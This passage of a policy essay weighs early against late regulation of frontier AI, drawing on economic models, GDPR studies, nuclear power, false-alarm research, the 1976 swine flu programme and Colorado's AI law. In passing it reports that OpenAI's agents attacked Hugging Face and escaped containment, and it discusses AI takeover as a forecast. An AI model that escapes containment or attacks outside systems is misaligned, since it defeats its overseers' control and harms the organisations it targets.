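Bostrom finds that when the rate of safety progress is allowed to vary, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers could learn much more by studying the actual system than by preparing for one that doesn't exist yet, though their progress would eventually slow. But a government can order a pause at that stage only if it has the legal power and the expertise, and both take time to build. His argument is therefore a reason to avoid slowing AI down early, but also a reason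 to prepare for a later pause.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Poorly designed rules might produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risks. A pause that let hardware and algorithms keep improving might end in a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. Supporters of a particular pause need to account for these possibilities when estimating how much danger it would remove.

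### What economic models can add

Economists have built several formal models of when to restrain a new technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, where a new technology raises productivity but may also do harm, and society learns about the risks over time. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, at an increasing pace. In the published version, they also find that if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal. This may be because a technology that improves faster could also do more harm, so it is worth learning more before relying on it. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports their tentative conclusion that a tax on machine learning combined with limits in particular sectors might work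 best.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risks whether or not it uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption so that society learns only by adopting the technology. Society then learns nothing by waiting, which removes much of the reason to wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who can't tell what a developer is learning. The developer may gain more from success than society does, or lose less from a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, so it may continue when the regulator would have stopped on the same evidence. A tax that rises with the amount of research can fail very badly. The policy with the best worst case is a fixed tax on taking part, no additional tax up to a certain level of research, and a hard quota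 at that level. If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the quota, which makes its expertise valuable.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a second model, in which people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. The policy that does best in the worst case is then a cap on how fast developers may scale the technology up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Going slowly at first makes it possible to stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo nevertheless write that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This judgement appears in the version dated 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

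Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also combine caution with learning. Taxing developers for the harm they might do doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one expects. Guerreiro and his co-authors propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

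The model closest to the dispute over dates, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), compares races to build powerful AI that end soon with races that end much later. In a short race, developers who skip safety work tend to win unless the risk of disaster is high. If skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps in such a race only when the probability of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers choose safety without regulation, and below it, everyone does better by going fast. In some long races, the model even shows a benefit from encouraging developers to take more risks.

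Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to understand the timescale of the race, which forecasters can't agree on. In the main version of their model, a careless developer that causes a disaster loses only its own winnings. A real disaster could kill people who never entered the race, so the 33 percent limit doesn't show how much risk of a catastrophe society should accept.

Two recent models start much closer to AGI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. His model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. In his example, companies working at full speed would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts, and the regulator allows a delay of up to 12 months. Without safeguards, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the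 ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months, even if companies devote all their computing power to it. Because their computing power keeps growing, they can then develop AI at the original pace with a smaller share of it and use more of the rest for safety. Under one such plan, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

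With these figures, h is 0.75 and the plan removes about 89 percent of the danger. If d is still 0.15, early action is worthwhile if it costs less than 10 percent of H, compared with 0.15 percent before. But the 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan treats the size of that reduction as the central unknown.

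How much of the danger a rule removes also depends on what it requires and whom it binds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies racing through the same period. Making each company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent. Limiting research at all three companies, so that the period lasts 69 months instead of 18, lowers it to about 4 percent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The research limit is the most effective rule in the model, but it delays AI by more than four years, the kind of delay that worries Bostrom.

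| Model | What is uncertain | How the model treats arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How harmful the technology is | Society decides how fast to adopt a technology that already exists |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, hard quota | Whether the technology is harmful, and what the developer has learned | The developer decides how far to go |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limits | The same | The developer decides how fast to scale up |
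| Guerreiro and colleagues | The cost to society | The developer has a system ready to test |
| Han and colleagues | Whether a careless developer suffers a setback | The race takes a fixed number of steps |
| Gan, risk ceilings | How productive safety research is | The date follows from how companies use their computing power |
| Gan, racing companies | Whether a catastrophe occurs | The date follows from how much research companies do |
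| Bostrom | How risky the system is | AGI becomes available after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the scenario |

None of these models assigns probabilities to arrival dates for AGI, such as a 25 percent chance within ten years and a 50 percent chance within twenty. They can help a legislator think about how dangerous the technology is and what a rule might achieve, but the legislator also needs forecasts and the lead times of institutions to estimate the chance that delay leaves people unprotected. Koh and Sanguanmoo partly fill this gap by extending their speed-limit model so that a slower pace also gives people time to build institutions and find technical solutions. A model that combined slow institutions with an uncertain arrival date would test the early-tail reply more directly.

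### Whether the reply could justify anything

Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because supporters of each extra measure can point to the same catastrophe. The break-even formula limits this spending, because all the measures a government adopts can't together remove more than the whole danger. With d at 0.15 and h at 0.05, the full set is worth at most 0.75 percent of H, and a tenth measure can only reduce the danger left by the first nine.

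The limit is useful only if H is also limited. If H includes trillions of possible future lives, 0.75 percent of it is more than the world economy could ever pay. The formula then favours any measure that might reduce the danger at all, and the decision depends on effects too small to check. At that point the argument does resemble the Pascal's Mugging that Karnofsky rejects.

A 10 to 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years is far too large to be Pascalian. People insure their houses against fire, which is much less likely. But the relevant probability for the decision is the chance that having the rule early would prevent a disaster. In the main example, this is 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about one in 670. If a useful warning comes half the time and the rule removes only 2 percent of the danger, it is about one in 13,000. With Ng's estimate of the risk, it is less than one in 300 million even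 if the rule removes a fifth of the danger and no warning comes.

One in 670 is well within the range that governments already take seriously. Engineers design large dams to withstand floods expected less than once in a thousand years. They can estimate those floods from rainfall and river records, but nobody has comparable records of how often AGI ends in disaster or how much a law reduces the danger, so an honest estimate might be ten times too high or too low. The smaller the estimated effect, the harder it is to be confident that a measure helps at all.

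One sensible check is whether a measure's benefits still exceed its cost when H is modest. If H is a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, funding a testing office early passes easily. A pause in training that cost $200 billion would fail even if it removed all of the danger, because early action could be worth at most 0.75 percent of H, or $75 billion. A supporter of the pause therefore has to argue that the disaster would be much larger or much more likely, and Irving argues both. That argument depends far more on how dangerous AGI would be than on when it will arrive.

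## What early and late regulation have cost in practice

Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured what they cost or prevent, and California's took effect only in January 2026. The best evidence on whether acting late is worse than acting early therefore comes from other fields, including data protection, nuclear power, chemicals and public health.

### What Europe's privacy law did to apps and start-ups

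The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. App developers must protect personal data and get users' consent to process it, and authorities can fine a company €20 million or 4 percent of its annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

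In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and launches of new apps fell by 47 percent. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches also prevents some hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users lose about 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of the privacy they gained.

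The fall in the number of existing apps probably had another cause. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that in December 2017 Google announced a new technical minimum for apps, then removed apps that developers hadn't updated. It was the store's first big removal of apps in ten years. On 29 March 2018 alone, eight weeks before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, much as it had before. Google had also tightened its review of new apps, which might explain part of the fall in launches.

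Google's removal of apps can't explain what developers reported, though. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher. The law clearly led developers to drop some apps, but these answers suggest a much smaller loss than a third of all apps.

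The evidence on investment comes from a better-designed study. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. If investors had become more cautious everywhere in 2018, the American figures would have fallen too. According to ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), a summary by a think tank critical of the law, the first draft found 18 percent fewer deals and a fall of more than half in the total invested. A press release on PR Newswire gives 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, which together imply a fall of about 51 percent in the total. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* gives a figure of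 36 percent for the version published in a marketing journal.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its pattern makes it more plausible that the law was responsible. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, finds the sharpest fall among newer companies, those that deal in data and those that sell to consumers, all of which the law would be expected to hurt most.

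The comparison could still exaggerate the worldwide loss. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and the law leads investors to move five from Europe to America. The gap is now ten deals, although the total hasn't changed. A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone, so European start-ups may have lost some expert backing as well as money. It is unclear how long the fall in investment lasted, because the original study covers little more than the law's first year.

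### Estimates for AI laws

There seems to be no independent estimate of what frontier rules cost developers. Industry groups have produced large figures for AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants Congress to override state AI laws. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that doing so would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035.

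Of this, $39 billion comes from cheaper contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over ten years. It estimates that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and assumes that overriding state laws would raise AI use at these firms by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a saving of 3 percent, or $39 billion.

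The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, starts with Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and assumes that the government will collect 17.3 percent of the increase. But the forecast covers AI's whole effect on the economy. Wagener credits all of it to overriding state laws, and so in effect assumes that those laws would otherwise wipe out every gain in productivity. If he had used the 20 percent increase he assumed in his own contract calculation, the override would account for only a sixth of the gain (0.2 / 1.2), or about $94 billion in tax revenue.

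Six months earlier, Wagener had used different forecasts to put the total at no more than $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Neither estimate accounts for the harm that state laws might prevent. Both include state AI laws of every kind, and CCIA counts 131 enacted in 2025. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

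The cost of a frontier law probably depends much more on whether it delays models than on how much paperwork it requires. As an invented example, suppose audits and compliance staff cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the threshold in Illinois, but only 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion. If a licensing office held up a new model that would have brought in $1 billion a month, a two-month delay could cost the company $2 billion, or 100 times its annual spending on audits and compliance staff.

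### Nuclear power and the long run

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power as a technology that fear held back for decades. They argue that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the United States stopped building new reactors and became more dependent on fossil fuels.

Hansen and Tickner show in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the decline began earlier. By September 1974, American utilities had delayed by a year or more 57 of the 191 nuclear plants they were building or planning. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine, and from 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 reactors. High oil prices had drained their finances, inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected.

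But regulation affects the cost of a reactor. A utility pays interest throughout construction, so a rule that adds a year to the work makes the plant more expensive even if the design stays the same. Hansen and Tickner's figures show that the accident did not start the decline, but not how much licensing contributed to it. If licensing did keep reactors from replacing coal, more people died from coal's air pollution as a result.

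### When governments acted late

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes, is the fullest collection of cases in which regulation came too late. Most of its historical chapters describe hazards that governments had been warned about but failed to control, such as leaded petrol, second-hand smoke and the mercury that poisoned people around Minamata in Japan. In many cases, there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and the businesses responsible were slow and sometimes obstructive.

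Late regulation didn't always solve the problem. After the European Community restricted a toxic ingredient in ship paint in 1989, manufacturers turned to other chemicals that also threatened marine life, according to the European Environment Agency. A law against very large training runs might similarly lead developers to use methods that need less computation but are no safer.

These cases show that governments can be disastrously slow, but not how often they are. The editors chose them with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that works on occupational and environmental health. They also looked for authors who had already studied each subject extensively, and people who have spent years on a neglected hazard are unlikely to think that governments were right to wait. The first volume, published in 2001, left out climate change because it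 still seemed too controversial. Because the collection favours warnings that have already proved right, legislators can't use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right.

A better approach would start with a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known. Allan Mazur came closer to this in a book described in Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had identified, and used several decades of later evidence to judge which fears were justified. Even that list includes only warnings that attracted public attention.

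Comparing a cautious government with a bold one might also help, but a suitable pair is hard to find. A comparison of 100 risks, cited in *Application of the Precautionary Principle*, found that neither the EU nor the United States was consistently more precautionary.

### How many alarms were false

Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the agency's 2013 volume because the first volume had no cases of unnecessary regulation. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, but they agreed in only four.

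A case qualified only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk wasn't there. About a third of the 88 cases failed because the risk was real, as with acid rain. In another third, such as the health effects of mobile phones, scientists hadn't settled the matter. The rest failed for other reasons. For example, some parents stopped vaccinating their children against measles, mumps and rubella because they mistakenly feared that the vaccine caused autism, but governments never restricted it.

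Four false alarms out of 88 cases doesn't mean that 95 percent of precautionary rules are justified, because the unsettled cases may still turn out to be false alarms. Among just the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, the false alarm rate is about 12 percent. That rate doesn't apply to regulation in general either, because the 88 cases came largely from lists that critics of regulation had compiled. Cambridge Network adds that "high confidence" was the authors' subjective judgement.

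The definition also leaves out the mistake that opponents of frontier rules worry about most, an excessive response to a real danger. If Congress banned all large models because a few could help terrorists, the ban wouldn't count as a false alarm even if a much lighter rule would have worked just as well.

Only one of the four false alarms led to a new restriction on a product, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin. Food irradiation is included because American regulators were reluctant to permit it. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The fourth, the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, is the most similar to early action on AGI because officials acted on a forecast of a disaster that hadn't happened.

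In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic followed, and the programme led to some deaths.

Ford's decision may still have been reasonable when he made it. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented half the cost of a similar pandemic, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about 7 percent. Counting the vaccine's side effects would raise that threshold.

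One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. In the pandemic of 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. The adviser's plan resembles the proposal to build regulatory capacity now and use it later. Storing the vaccine in 1976 would have avoided the deaths it caused, but if the flu had returned, waiting might have killed many more people.

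False alarms can also make it harder to deal with the next danger. Mazur notes that they waste money, frighten people needlessly and damage regulators' credibility. Ord and Bostrom have the same fear about premature warnings and pauses in AI.

### Whether governments can undo an early rule

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that had passed both chambers by overwhelming majorities.

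Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier act's requirements to manage risks and assess the impact of AI systems. Companies will instead have to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct inaccurate data and request human review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the change to wider concern about overregulation, which also led the EU to postpone part of its AI Act.

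Colorado replaced an early AI law within two years, which is evidence against the fear that early rules are permanent. But legislators had an unusually easy case, because the law had never taken effect. Companies hadn't spent years adapting to it, and nobody had come to rely on its protection. Since it was never enforced, nobody can check the predictions of its economic harm, such as the projection of 40,000 lost jobs and $7 billion in lost output cited by Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce.

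The repeal should also worry supporters of early rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Easy repeal, like a sunset clause, limits the damage from a bad rule but may remove a good one before anybody needs it.

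In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin after it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning on products containing saccharin. Later research indicated that the cancers in rats did not mean saccharin was dangerous to people, and the agency withdrew its proposal in 1991. Congress did not repeal the warning requirement until 2000.

Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that the cost of complying with a law affects how long it lasts. Colorado's original law threatened many companies with large costs, so they fought it. A label costs little to print, so fewer people had a strong reason to campaign against it. If frontier AI rules work the same way, a useless but inexpensive reporting duty may survive for decades, while developers will have the money and motive to fight a costly rule. Large developers might defend a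 costly rule, however, if it protected them from competition.

### Whether delay leads to harsher rules

Some supporters of early regulation argue that it is in the industry's own interest. John Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could lead to a public backlash and "regulatory overreaction". If he is right, a company that wants light rules in 2035 should accept some now.

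Drug regulation offers some support for this. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The American regulator had kept it off the market, so the existing rules had largely worked. Congress still passed a much stricter law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Legislators had been considering tighter rules before the disaster, but the disaster gave them the votes to pass the law.

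But a harsher rule passed after a disaster isn't necessarily an overreaction, because the disaster also gives people information about the risk. Few people today would want companies to sell medicines without showing that they work. A case supports Thornhill's argument only if legislators went further than the new evidence justified.

Nuclear power is a weaker example than it first appears, because orders for reactors collapsed before Three Mile Island. The industry's history also casts doubt on the idea that early rules prevent a backlash. The United States had licensed commercial reactors since the 1950s, but the accident happened anyway, and the regulator then added new requirements.

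Even if disasters lead to excessive rules, the argument adds little to the case for an early rule unless that rule makes disaster less likely. Suppose unprepared AGI has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, an early rule would cut this to 4 percent, and a backlash would cost $1 trillion. The rule would then save an expected $10 billion by avoiding backlash. A rule that doesn't reduce the chance of disaster saves nothing, unless having a regulator in place makes legislators less likely to panic. That is plausible, but none of these cases tests it. The argument also doesn't apply to the disaster Irving fears, because no one would survive it.

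### What applies to a handful of developers

A well-designed frontier law would probably cost less than studies of the GDPR suggest. The GDPR applied to a vast number of businesses, many with little revenue and uncertain prospects, so even a modest fixed cost could make an app not worth launching. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would exempt the smallest developers.

Rules that apply only to the largest AI developers could still hurt start-ups indirectly. Many start-ups build products on the leading companies' models, so a rule that delays those models also delays the start-ups. A growing developer might also stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties above it. Because so few companies are at the frontier, losing one new competitor could matter more than losing thousands of apps, and nobody can predict which competitor would have had the best ideas, including ideas about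 safety.

The small number of developers makes a law's costs easier to measure. Congress could require each company to report the hours its staff spend on compliance and how long the rules delay each release. A few years of these reports would be a much better guide than CCIA's estimate, but an auditor would need to check them because the companies would have a reason to exaggerate.

The lessons about acting late apply best to dangers that have already appeared. Leaded petrol and mercury were harming people while governments hesitated, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped containment. An AI takeover is still a forecast, as the swine flu epidemic was in 1976, so the agency's cases are much weaker evidence for a pause in training.

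These cases are better evidence for making companies disclose what they know. The businesses in the agency's history often played down early warnings about their products, and independent research helped expose the danger. Frontier developers similarly hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models, and outsiders can't study a model they don't know exists.
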